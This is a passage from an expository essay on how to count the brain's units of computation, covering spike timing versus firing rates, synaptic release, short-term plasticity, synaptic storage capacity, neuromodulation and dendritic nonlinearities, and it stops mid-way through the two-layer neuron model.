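In 1993, William Softky and Christof Koch started an argument about whether cortical neurons add up their inputs at all, given how irregularly they fire. As Brette recounts their reasoning, a large cortical neuron has about 10,000 synapses. If the inputs are random and independent, and the neuron simply adds them up, their fluctuations should nearly cancel and leave an almost constant total. The neuron would then fire regularly, but real cortical neurons fire irregularly.

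If a cell fired after every hundredth spike it received, and those spikes arrived at random, the intervals between its own spikes would vary by only about 10 per cent of their average. The intervals in a Poisson train vary by 100 per cent. Softky and Koch concluded that neurons don't add up inputs over a long period. They proposed that a neuron instead uses nonlinear processes in its dendrites to detect inputs that arrive within about a millisecond of each other. Precise timing would then be essential, and the neuron's output would be rare and irregular because such coincidences are.

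Michael Shadlen and William Newsome replied in 1994, and again in 1998, that the contradiction disappears if excitation and inhibition roughly balance. The average input then leaves the cell's voltage below threshold, and the cell fires only when a chance fluctuation pushes the voltage above it. The cell can add up thousands of inputs and still fire irregularly, without detecting coincidences. On their account, the voltage drifts randomly towards the threshold, so the output preserves little of the input's timing and only the rates can carry a message. Because one cell's rate is unreliable over short periods, the brain would have to average the rates of a group of cells.

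Brette cites recordings from inside neurons in which the voltage spends most of its time well below threshold, as the balanced account predicts. But *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (2022) objects that Shadlen and Newsome's model, with uncorrelated inputs, also predicts small fluctuations in voltage with a bell-shaped distribution. Recordings in living animals have instead found quiet periods interrupted by large, brief jumps, as would be expected if many input cells sometimes fired together.

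Softky replied that a spike triggered by a fluctuation isn't random, because the input spikes determined when the fluctuation happened. Mainen and Sejnowski had recorded precise responses to fluctuating currents, which supports this. Shadlen and Newsome had therefore shown that irregular firing is compatible with adding up inputs, but not that spike times are meaningless.

Brette also argues that very weak correlations between inputs can undermine the rate account. If each of N independent inputs contributes a variance of 1, their combined variance is N. An average correlation of c between pairs of inputs adds roughly cN². The two terms are equal when c is 1/N, so for a neuron with 10,000 inputs, an average correlation of 0.0001 is enough to double the variance. A neuron that fires only on fluctuations will fire faster when this variance rises, even if none of its inputs changes its rate.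 Experimenters usually treat correlations much larger than this as zero. Brette argues that neurons create correlations of about this size by responding to each other's spikes. Rates are therefore least likely to be a complete account in the balanced state, which had been used to defend the rate account against Softky and Koch.

### One extra spike in a living rat

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated that one extra spike in one neuron in the whisker area of the cortex in living rats leads to about 28 extra spikes among the cells it contacts. They based this figure on voltage recordings from inside neurons. They also detected a rise in the local firing rate after a single spike, using a second electrode outside the cells.

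If each of the 28 spikes has a similar effect, two brains that differed at first by only one spike would soon differ by thousands. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of the stimulus. That is a substantial part of the 15 or 20 millivolts between rest and threshold, and it would make exact spike times hard to reproduce. They argued that the brain could compute reliably only by using firing rates or by sending volleys of spikes so large and sudden that the noise hardly affects when the next cells fire. Their recordings contained very few of the voltage jumps that such volleys would cause, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on rates.

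The measurements matter because London and colleagues changed the activity of neurons instead of only observing it. Their conclusion is weaker because it depends on ruling out every kind of timing code except large volleys. Brette replies that a system can be unpredictable in the long run without being random from moment to moment. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, but rain still tends to follow a sharp fall in air pressure. Likewise, spikes could follow each other in a precise and meaningful order for tens of milliseconds, even if no pattern ever recurred at the same time after a stimulus. Most spike-based theories require only that neurons fire at the right times relative to each other.

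Brette gives another way precise firing could look like noise. Suppose two neurons have the same effect on the cells that receive their signals, and the circuit needs exactly one spike from the pair. Whichever fires first prevents the other from firing. Someone recording from only one neuron would see it fire on about half the trials, apparently at random, even though the pair produced exactly one spike on every trial.

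Later work suggests that the amount of noise depends on what the cortex is doing. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, simulated a piece of rat cortex in biological detail. The unreliable release of neurotransmitter made the simulated activity diverge rapidly from one run to the next, much as London and colleagues would expect. But a weak input from the thalamus could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times.

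Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from neurons in the layer of cortex that receives most of the input from the thalamus while mice moved their whiskers to feel an object. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in periods lasting only milliseconds after a touch, and the number of spikes per touch varied less than in a Poisson process, often by as little as is mathematically possible. For example, because a neuron can't fire half a spike, one that averages half a spike per touch varies least by firing once on half of the touches and not at all on the others, which gives a variance of 0.25. A Poisson neuron with the same average has a variance of 0.5. These results count against the idea that cortical neurons are always as noisy as London and colleagues' argument requires, but they come from an early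 stage of the cortex, where a sudden touch provides a strong common signal.

There is also some doubt about how one cell's firing affects its neighbours. Knauer and Stüttgen cite a finding that a single added spike raised local firing by 0.06 spikes per second, from a baseline of about 1. In their own preliminary experiment, they made 17 neurons in two anaesthetised rats fire short trains of spikes and recorded 630 signals from nearby cells. Average firing fell by 0.05 spikes per second. The experiment was small, and the two results don't necessarily conflict, since a train can recruit inhibition that a single spike does not.

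Dietmar Plenz, whose group has added spikes to single cortical neurons in awake mice, takes results of this kind as evidence that the single spike is the brain's core unit of computation. In Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *How single neurons broadcast novelty through the brain* (2025), Plenz reports that one spike is enough to affect the surrounding network and that two, four or ten within 100 milliseconds make no qualitative difference. The effect grows linearly with the number of spikes. But if each spike in a 100-millisecond period adds about the same amount, the total effect depends on how many there were, as a rate theory predicts. The finding is evidence against a need for bursts or synchrony, but it doesn't settle whether the unit is the spike or the rate.

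### Whether a rate can be a cause

Brette thinks most of this debate has asked the wrong question. Both theories predict that spikes and rates will vary with the stimulus, so finding information in either one doesn't show which the brain computes with. Blood oxygen in the visual cortex also varies with the angle of a bar that an animal is looking at, but nobody thinks the cortex computes with oxygen. The same might be true of firing rates. If neurons fire a precisely timed spike whenever they need to correct an error, a neuron with more errors to correct will fire faster. Its rate will then reflect how much correcting it does, even though it computes with the individual spikes.

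The theories really disagree, according to Brette, about what causes what. A neuron's channels and synapses respond to spikes. A rate is a description of those spikes, calculated from them, and no synapse receives one. Rate theorists must therefore show that they can leave the individual spikes out and still predict what the network will do. Brette states this as a condition. Let S be the operation by which a neuron turns incoming spike trains into an outgoing one, and let R be the calculation of rates from spike trains. A rate theory works if there is some rule f such that, for any incoming spikes x,

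R(S(x)) = f(R(x))

A rule f that calculates a cell's output rate from its input rates must give the same answer as calculating the output spikes and then taking their rate. Some cells might fire only when spikes from two inputs arrive together. If each input fires 10 times a second, such a cell fires 10 times a second when the inputs always fire together and stays silent when they never do. The input rates are the same in both cases, so no rule f can give both answers.

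Modellers have found networks in which the condition roughly holds. In *Complementarity of Spike- and Rate-Based Dynamics of Neural Systems*, Wilson, Robinson and colleagues (2012) could compare spike and rate descriptions directly because their model neurons had simple spiking behaviour with a known equivalent in rates. Nicolas Brunel and others derived rate equations for larger networks by assuming that connections are sparse and random and that each neuron has plenty of noise of its own. Brette objects that neither assumption fits real cortex, where neurons form clusters, often connect in both directions, and have little internal noise. In simulations, the rate equations become inaccurate as the neurons become more densely connected.

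Brette overstates the case in concluding that the rate view has almost no empirical or theoretical support and survives because it is convenient. The temperature of a gas is also an average, over the motion of its molecules, and it is still reasonable to say that heating the gas made its container burst. Brette uses the same comparison and accepts that rates could play such a role if the condition held. But someone has to establish that the condition holds for each kind of circuit, and nobody has done so for most of the cortex.

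Muscles are the best case for rates. Each spike in a motor nerve fibre causes a twitch that lasts much longer than the spike, so successive twitches add up. The muscle thereby averages the spikes into a fairly smooth force that depends on how often the fibre fires. In *Why do neurons spike?*, a collection of blog posts, Brette argues that timing still matters. When a muscle holds a steady position, its motor neurons fire at regular intervals, and a random train with the same average rate would produce a less steady force. But Brette concedes that the difference may be small, and a rate theory only needs to be a good approximation.

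### Sufficiency, use and counting

Brette's condition is the test of sufficiency in mathematical form. Firing rates do well on it where the receiving cell or muscle responds slowly and combines many inputs, but they fail it in the barn owl's brainstem, where the arrival times of spikes matter.

The test of use is hard to apply to firing rates because an experimenter who changes a neuron's rate also changes its spike times. If behaviour then changes, either could be the cause. Good evidence for rates therefore has to include a comparison in which the spike times change but the rate does not, and the effect stays the same. The findings on Purkinje cells and eye movements come close to this. The mice that learned to distinguish amounts of cortical activity, but not its slow timing, are further evidence that some tasks depend mainly on rates.

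Counting firing rates is harder still, partly because a rate depends on the time window used to measure it. If a neuron fires four spikes within 20 milliseconds and then stays silent for the rest of the second, its rate is 200 spikes per second over the first 20 milliseconds, 40 over the first 100 and 4 over the whole second. Counting rates as the brain's units also requires deciding how often a neuron produces a new one. Taking a value every 100 milliseconds gives ten per second for each neuron, and taking one every 10 milliseconds gives a hundred. If 100 neurons have to act together before downstream cells can read the rate quickly, it may make more sense to assign one value to the whole group, which divides the total by 100. The response speed of the receiving cells could narrow these choices, but it varies between cells and with the state of the network, so no single window would suit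 the whole brain.

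## Synaptic events and the chemical signals around them

Spikes and firing rates describe a neuron's output, but the effect of that output on another neuron depends on the synapses between them. Most attempts to total the brain's computation therefore count synaptic events. A synaptic event is the arrival of a spike at a synapse and, when the synapse releases transmitter, the response in the receiving cell.

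The choice also owes a lot to artificial neural networks. A unit in such a network takes a number x from each input, multiplies it by a weight w, and adds up the results:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each input requires one multiplication and one addition. A synapse seems to do something similar, with its strength as the weight. If the input x only indicates whether a spike arrived, it is always 1 or 0, so the multiplication is trivial and the synapse adds its weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith therefore starts with an estimate of one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, and none between spikes.

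Researchers disagree about how much computation even this simple picture requires. A simulation that updates every synapse once a millisecond makes 1,000 updates per second at each one, though a synapse may receive only one spike in that second. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith discusses, thought it mattered that the response to a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and allowed at least 40 FLOPs per spike to reproduce that shape. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought modellers could summarise the shape easily or leave it out.

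### From the arriving spike to the current

A terminal stores transmitter in sacs called vesicles. A few of them sit ready at a patch of membrane called the active zone, directly opposite the receiving cell. When a spike lets calcium into the terminal, the calcium can bind to sensor proteins and trigger these vesicles to release their transmitter. At most excitatory synapses in the cortex the transmitter is glutamate, which binds mainly to two kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors stay open for longer, but they pass much current only if the receiving cell's voltage is already raised.

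Early experiments on frog muscle showed that transmitter comes in packets, which later turned out to be the vesicles. As Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022), in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, explain, this led to a formula for the average strength of a connection:

strength = N × p × q

N is the number of sites that can release a vesicle, p is the probability that each one does so when a spike arrives, and q is the response to one vesicle. A single weight combines all three, so it can't distinguish between two synapses that have the same average strength but behave differently, such as one that produces a small response to nearly every spike and one that produces a large response to a few of them.

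The response also depends on the receiving cell's voltage. The current through open channels is roughly I = g × (E − V), where g measures how easily ions pass, V is the cell's voltage, and E is the voltage at which the current would stop. For AMPA receptors, E is close to zero. If the cell is at −70 millivolts, the difference is 70 millivolts, but if other inputs have already raised the voltage to −50, the difference is 50. The same open channels then pass 29 per cent less current, so the effect of one synapse depends on the others, which it would not in the artificial network.

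### Releases that fail

Dürst and colleagues measured glutamate release at individual synapses in slices of rat hippocampus. They gave single neurons a protein that glows when it binds glutamate, made the neurons fire one spike at a time, and looked for a flash at each terminal. With calcium near its natural concentration, a spike caused release only 26 per cent of the time on average, usually of one vesicle. When they quadrupled the calcium, release rose to 87 per cent, often with several vesicles at once. Neighbouring terminals on the same axon failed on different trials, which suggests that the spike had reached both and that each terminal failed independently.

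Other estimates are similar. *Astrocytes Optimize the Synaptic Transmission of Information* uses 0.2 as an average for the hippocampus. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* derives 0.31 for the visual cortex of cats and 0.45 for that of rats from a model of energy use. But the probability varies widely even among synapses of one axon, as Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues (2012) note in *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter Release Efficacy by Variable Ca2+ Influx*. Much of this evidence comes from slices or cultured cells. Transmission might differ in a living brain, where concentrations of ions and other chemicals are different, according to *In Vivo Measurement of Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Connectivity and Synaptic Transmission*.

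Suppose a neuron with 7,000 output synapses fires once, and each synapse has a 0.3 probability of releasing transmitter. This is one event if we count spikes, 7,000 if we count arrivals at synapses, and about 2,100 if we count releases. If the synapses act independently, the number of releases has a standard deviation of √(7,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 38, so it varies little from spike to spike.

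A receiving cell gets a much less steady signal. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped 1,735 connections between pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in a small block of mouse visual cortex. They found only one synapse in 89 per cent of these connections. A cell with a single such synapse would miss seven out of ten spikes from that neuron.

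Counting vesicles may give yet another number. Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016), in *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, estimated that synapses from pyramidal cells onto one type of inhibitory cell have 6.2 release sites per active zone in humans and 1.6 in rats. If all 7,000 synapses had six release sites, each with a 0.3 probability of releasing a vesicle after a spike, about 88 per cent of the synapses would release at least one vesicle, and the total would be about 12,600 vesicles.

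Whether to count arrivals or releases depends partly on whether the failures serve a purpose. If they are only noise, a model can replace each synapse with its average effect and count arrivals. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) suggests that the failures might be useful. Some methods of statistical inference work by drawing random samples, and engineers sometimes switch off random parts of an artificial network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. Carlsmith suspects that brains have unreliable synapses mostly because reliable ones would need more release sites, and thinks that imitating the randomness would take few extra operations. But Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in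 more complicated ways.

### A weight that changes with every spike

A synapse's strength also depends on how recently it was active. Each release uses up some of the available vesicles, which weakens the response to the next spike. This is called short-term depression. Calcium left over from the last spike has the opposite effect, short-term facilitation, because it makes further release more likely.

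Most modellers describe both with the Tsodyks–Markram model, which *Dynamical Synapses Enhance Neural Information Processing* (2011) credits to a 1998 paper by Misha Tsodyks, Klaus Pawelzik and Henry Markram. It tracks two quantities. One is x, the fraction of the synapse's transmitter that is ready for release. The other is u, the fraction of the ready transmitter that a spike would use, which acts as a release probability. As *Reshaping Neural Representation via Associative, Presynaptic Short-Term Plasticity* (2026) explains, the strength at any moment is the product of these two and a fixed weight w:

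response to a spike = w × u × x

Brian's *Short-term plasticity*, part of the manual for a program that simulates neurons, gives the rules for updating x and u. Between spikes, x recovers towards 1 and u returns to its resting value U, at speeds set by the time constants τₓ and τᵤ:

dx/dt = (1 − x) / τₓ

du/dt = (U − u) / τᵤ

Immediately after each spike, the ready transmitter falls by the amount used, and u rises by a fraction U of its distance from 1:

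x becomes x − ux

u becomes u + U(1 − u)

Depression dominates when U is large and x recovers slowly. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), for example, uses U = 0.5, τₓ = 500 milliseconds and τᵤ = 20 milliseconds. With spikes 50 milliseconds apart, the second and third responses are 57 and 35 per cent as large as the first. Facilitation dominates if U is 0.1, τₓ is 50 milliseconds and τᵤ is 500 milliseconds, and the second and third responses are then about 175 and 228 per cent as large as the first.

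In the depressing synapse, the number of arriving spikes can be a very poor guide to how much signal gets through. During a long, steady train of r spikes per second, x settles where recovery balances use, at an average of about x = 1 / (1 + u r τₓ). With u held at 0.5 and τₓ at half a second, the total response per second, u x r, is 1.67 (in units of w) at 20 spikes per second and 1.92 at 100. Five times as many spikes increase the response by only 15 per cent. Such a synapse mostly transmits changes in the firing rate. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike* compares depressing synapses to filters that pass low frequencies and facilitating ones to filters that pass high frequencies.

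The same synapse can facilitate or depress, depending on the calcium level. Dürst and colleagues also recorded from connected pairs of neurons while making the first neuron fire twice, 48 milliseconds apart. The second response was typically 156 per cent of the first at low calcium and 86 per cent at high calcium. Synapses also differ between species. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, connections between pyramidal cells in the upper layers of human cortex only depress, but they recover within half a second after a train of 30 spikes per second, while rodent synapses do not.

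These dynamics make the comparison with a multiplication harder to defend. A program that follows the equations has to store two extra numbers for each synapse. For every spike, it performs about a dozen additions and multiplications and calculates two exponentials, instead of a single addition. That doesn't mean the brain needs all of this. But if a circuit uses synaptic depression to detect changes in its input, a model with fixed weights will get the circuit's behaviour wrong however many operations it performs.

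### Location and learning

A vesicle released far from the cell body has a much smaller effect there than one released nearby, because some of the current leaks out of the dendrite along the way. Synapses may partly compensate for this loss. *Release probability increases towards distal dendrites boosting high-frequency signal transfer* reports that in the rat hippocampus, more distant synapses are more likely to release transmitter. Location also matters because neighbouring synapses can strengthen each other's effects, which is the main reason for considering the dendritic branch a unit.

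Over longer periods, activity changes the weight itself. If a synapse is active when the receiving cell's voltage is high, its NMDA receptors let in calcium. A large rise in calcium sets off reactions that strengthen the synapse by adding AMPA receptors and enlarging it (long-term potentiation), while a smaller, longer rise tends to weaken it (long-term depression). An arriving spike can therefore both pass on a signal and help determine how strongly the synapse will pass on later ones. In an artificial network these are usually separate calculations, and Carlsmith estimates the computation each requires separately.

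### What a synapse can store

Bartol and colleagues asked how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, which are tiny bulbs on the surface of a dendrite, and a spine's volume is a good indicator of the synapse's strength. The team searched a fully mapped 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus for places where one axon formed synapses on two spines of the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes, and the receiving cell has responded in the same way near both, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

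They analysed 17 of these pairs, including some from two other rats, and found that the spines in a pair were almost identical in volume, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3 per cent of the average. Across all the spines, the largest was about 60 times the size of the smallest. They calculated that about 26 sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time. Since log₂ 26 is 4.7, a synapse could store 4.7 bits. A stricter criterion of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

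Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), including three of the same researchers, revised the method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*. They point out that the original calculation assumed synapses of every size between the smallest and the largest, even where the sample contained none. Adding a single unusually large spine from an older study would have raised the number of sizes from 26 to 39. The new method sorts the observed spines into bins as wide as the typical difference within a pair, and adding the same spine raises the total only from 24 to 25. Some of the 24 sizes are more common than others, so the stored information comes to 4.1 bits, rather than the 4.59 bits possible if all were equally common. This agrees with the earlier result, which is reassuring about the method, but both analyses rest largely on the same small block of tissue.

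Estimates differ in other parts of the brain. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* finds only 5 sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. In the mouse cortex, Dorkenwald and colleagues could describe the size of a synapse between upper-layer pyramidal cells as the sum of two parts, one either small or large and the other continuously variable. When two synapses connected the same two cells, the first part tended to match between them, but the second did not. If matching indicates stored information, as Bartol and colleagues assumed, these synapses may store only about one bit from the activity of the two cells. However, many of the paired synapses were on different branches, where local conditions could have differed. The two distinct sizes also disappeared when the researchers included a wider range of cortical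 synapses.

These figures describe what someone with a microscope could read from a synapse, but the receiving cell can read it only through its releases. Bartol and colleagues calculate that, for a release probability p, reaching a relative error c requires averaging over (1 − p) / (p × c²) spikes. With p at 0.3 and c at 8.3 per cent, that is about 340 spikes, or nearly six minutes at one spike per second. They suggest that the chemical reactions that set a spine's size average over such periods, but a neuron cannot wait that long to read the synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes a similar distinction between the number of states a synapse can be in, which gives an upper bound, and the information that a network can retrieve through its spikes. The total information stored also cannot be found simply by multiplying the bits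 per synapse by the number of synapses, because synapses can hold information jointly, as *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* shows in a model network.

Storage is also a different quantity from operations. A synapse that receives no spikes for an hour still holds its 4.7 bits but transmits nothing. One that receives ten spikes a second does ten times as much work as one that receives a single spike a second, regardless of how much either stores. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both can be expressed in bits. A 1998 estimate by Nick Bostrom, included in Carlsmith's review, multiplied the number of signals crossing synapses by 5 bits each and treated the result as operations. van Son's measure deliberately combines the two quantities by adding up stored information at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, a silent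 synapse with 4.7 bits would score 4,700 bits per second. The storage figures do help estimate the numerical precision needed when converting to machine operations. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, which is less than the 16 or 32 bits of a standard FLOP.

### Signals that do not pass through the wiring

Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and norepinephrine spread to many cells at once. They usually act on receptors that start chemical reactions inside a cell instead of opening a channel directly. These reactions can change how easily the cell fires or how much transmitter its terminals release, for seconds or longer. Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, come from larger vesicles and can travel further. Gap junctions, the channels that join some cells directly, carry current continuously and usually in both directions, in proportion to the voltage difference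 between the cells.

The worm *C. elegans* has provided a direct test of how much such signals matter, because researchers have had a nearly complete map of its synapses and gap junctions since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and looked for changes in calcium, a sign of activity, in the other neurons of the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals spread differently than models based on the wiring diagram predicted, and the measured map predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than those models did.

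They then repeated the measurements in mutant worms that can't release the vesicles that hold neuropeptides. Some of the signals disappeared, including signals between neurons that have no direct connection but do have a matching peptide and receptor. Some of the lost signals had taken less than a second, so neuropeptides are not always slow. The mutants had lacked this release all their lives, so their circuits may have developed differently. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a list of synapses and their strengths is not enough to predict this worm's neural activity. It is unknown how far the same is true of a mammal's cortex, where fast synapses and spikes do much more of the signalling.

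In mammals, some of the best recent evidence concerns astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells whose fine branches surround many synapses. Three papers in *Science* in May 2025 found that astrocytes relay signals from norepinephrine, which the brain releases during arousal. In *Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses*, Lefton and colleagues studied the mouse hippocampus, where norepinephrine weakens synaptic transmission. This effect persisted when they removed the relevant receptor from neurons, but not when they removed it from astrocytes. The astrocytes respond to norepinephrine by releasing ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cell, and adenosine makes the nerve terminals release less transmitter.

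Chen and colleagues found a similar chain in young zebrafish (*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*). When swimming fails to move a fish forward, norepinephrine first makes it try harder, and then the slower signal through the astrocytes makes it give up. Guttenplan and colleagues showed that in fruit flies, a relative of norepinephrine determines whether astrocytes respond to other transmitters (*GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*).

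The synaptic event is still important in the mouse result, because the signal ends by changing release probability. A modeller could include that change as a slow adjustment to U in the Tsodyks–Markram equations. Carlsmith finds it plausible that neuromodulators, gap junctions and glia matter to what the brain does but add little to the number of operations needed to model it. Signals that change over seconds and affect thousands of synapses together could take little computation to model, but they can still be essential to explaining brain function.

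### Memory inside the cell

The psychologist Randy Gallistel rejects the assumption that the brain stores memories in synapses. Animals remember quantities, such as distances and durations, and calculate with them. A desert ant that has wandered far from its nest can walk almost straight back, so it must keep a running record of its distance and direction. In Gallistel's view, a synapse strengthened by repeated pairings of two events can't store such a number in usable form, because its strength combines the effects of the number of pairings, the time between them and much else. *Cellular computation and cognition* adds that potentiation lasts hours or days and that changes in spines probably last a few months at most, while some memories last a lifetime. Gallistel proposes that the brain stores these memories in molecules inside neurons, perhaps RNA or DNA, which are stable and take little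 energy to maintain.

Supporters most often cite an experiment by Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), reported in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*. The researchers stimulated the input fibres of Purkinje cells in ferrets and, after a fixed delay of a few tenths of a second, stimulated a second input that acts as a teaching signal. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the right moment. Because the electrical stimulation contained no pattern that could have marked the delay, the researchers concluded that the cell itself times it. This is difficult to explain by a change in synaptic strength alone, but it doesn't show that the cell stores the delay in a molecule like RNA, since slow chemical reactions at its receptors might also time it.

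The main objection is that nobody knows how the brain would store or retrieve such a memory. *Cellular computation and cognition* says that no known mechanism could translate a pattern of synaptic strengths into a sequence of RNA or DNA, and that the idea conflicts with most of what biologists know about cells. It also suggests that associations at one level may encode symbols at a higher one, in which case a number could be spread over many synapses even if no single synapse holds it. The argument from instability is also open to question. Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, found that a small fraction of the spines that mice form during new experiences last for the rest of the animals' lives.

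*Cellular computation and cognition* accepts much of the criticism of synapses but not the RNA or DNA code, and proposes that neurons also store information in the shape of their dendrites and in chemical marks that control their genes. If so, 4 or 5 bits per synapse would underestimate what a neuron remembers. The effect on operations is less clear. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model may be able to reproduce those signals without reproducing the chemistry.

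### The three tests at the synapse

There is strong evidence that the brain uses synaptic strength. In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) trained rats to fear the activation of one pathway into the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Stimulating that pathway in a pattern that weakens synapses removed the fear response, and a pattern that strengthens synapses brought it back. Because they changed many synapses together, the result shows that synaptic strengths matter, but not that behaviour depends on any individual synaptic event.

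Whether synaptic events are enough to predict a circuit's activity depends on what the description of each event includes. Spike arrivals and fixed synaptic weights are not enough for a synapse that depresses strongly. Adding the synapse's recent history and its location on the cell may be enough to predict the next few hundred milliseconds in many circuits, as long as neuromodulator levels stay roughly constant during that time. In the worm, some neuropeptide signals are too fast for that assumption to hold.

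Arrivals and releases both pass the counting test, but the example above has more than three times as many arrivals as releases. Vesicles also sometimes fuse without a spike, so some releases have no matching arrival. A gap junction has no events to count, because current flows through it for as long as the two cells' voltages differ.

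## Dendritic branches as processing units

Because neighbouring synapses can strengthen or weaken each other's effects, some neuroscientists look for the basic unit at a level between the synapse and the neuron, in the dendritic subunit. A dendritic subunit is a stretch of dendrite that combines its own inputs before passing the result to the cell body. It combines them nonlinearly, meaning that its response to several inputs at once differs from the sum of its responses to each one alone.

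The alternative to treating branches as processing units is the point neuron, a model cell with no spatial extent that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. A synapse's location matters in this model only because a distant synapse may have a smaller weight. If real neurons worked this way, we could explain what they compute without mentioning branches.

### Summing and saturation in a passive dendrite

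A dendrite is passive if it has no channels that respond to voltage. Wilfrid Rall, who founded the theory of how dendrites combine signals, treated it as a leaky electrical cable. In such a cable, as Tran-Van-Minh, Cazé and colleagues (2015), in *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations*, explain, a voltage change becomes slower as well as smaller on its way to the cell body. For a steady voltage in a long, uniform cable,

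V(x) = V₀ e^(−x/λ)

where V₀ is the voltage change at the synapse and V(x) is the change at a distance x from it. The space constant λ is the distance over which the change falls to 37 per cent of its original size. Brief signals fade sooner because some of their current goes into charging the membrane. For small inhibitory neurons in the cerebellum, whose dendrites are about 100 micrometres long, Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues give a λ of 300 micrometres for steady voltages and 50 for brief synaptic ones. By the formula, a steady voltage would keep 72 per cent of its size over 100 micrometres and a brief one only 14 per cent. Recordings from the touch area of living mice, in *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (2026), also show isolated synaptic signals fading strongly before they reach the cell body.

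A passive dendrite can still combine inputs nonlinearly, because each open synapse reduces the voltage difference that drives current through the others. Consider a short piece of dendrite that rests at −70 millivolts and receives steady excitation through channels whose current stops at zero. If G is the total conductance of the open synapses and L is the conductance of the membrane's own leak, the voltage rises by

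70 × G / (G + L) millivolts

Suppose each synapse has half the conductance of the leak. One synapse then raises the voltage by 23 millivolts. If the effects simply added, two synapses would raise it by 47 millivolts and four by 93, but they raise it by only 35 and 47. The rise can't exceed 70 millivolts, however many synapses open. Neuroscientists call this levelling off saturation. Synapses on separate branches interfere with each other much less, so a neuron with saturating dendrites responds more strongly to scattered inputs than to clustered ones.

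The effect of inhibition also depends on its location. Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024), in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, point out that an inhibitory synapse on one branch can cancel the excitation there and leave other branches almost unaffected, while inhibition near the cell body weakens input from all of them. Many pyramidal cells in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, are an exception because their axon grows out of a dendrite instead of the cell body. Excitation on that dendrite reaches the axon before it meets the inhibition at the cell body, so this branch can still make the cell fire when the others can't.

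### NMDA spikes and calcium spikes

Most dendrites are electrically active. One active synapse rarely raises the local voltage enough for its NMDA receptors to pass much current, but several neighbouring synapses active together can, through their AMPA receptors. The NMDA current then raises the voltage further, which opens more NMDA receptors. Past a certain point this feedback sustains itself and produces an NMDA spike, a large voltage event that usually stays within one branch. Two groups of inputs that each have a small effect alone can therefore have a much larger effect together if they share a branch.

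NMDA receptors and voltage-sensitive calcium channels can also hold a dendrite at a raised voltage for tens of milliseconds or more. Inputs that arrive during this plateau have a greater effect than usual, so they don't have to coincide exactly with the earlier ones.

Calcium spikes often involve a larger part of the cell. The pyramidal neurons of layer 5, one of the deeper layers of the cortex, have a thick apical dendrite that rises towards the brain's surface and branches near the top. When the cell fires, the spike travels down the axon and also backwards into the dendrites. If it reaches the apical dendrite at about the same time as synaptic input, the two can set off a calcium spike, which travels to the cell body and typically causes a burst of ordinary spikes. The upper branches of these neurons receive signals from other areas of cortex, and the lower ones receive sensory signals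 through the thalamus. Stingl and colleagues suggest that calcium spikes help combine these signals.

### The two-layer model

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, asked whether a simple formula could capture all this machinery. They used a compartmental model, which divides a neuron into many short segments and solves the electrical equations for each. Theirs represented a pyramidal cell from CA1, a region of the hippocampus. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency, in many different arrangements across the apical dendrites, and recorded how fast the simulated cell fired. A formula with two stages predicted the firing rate:

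nⱼ = w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + …

y = g( a₁s(n₁) + a₂s(n₂) + … + aₘs(nₘ) )

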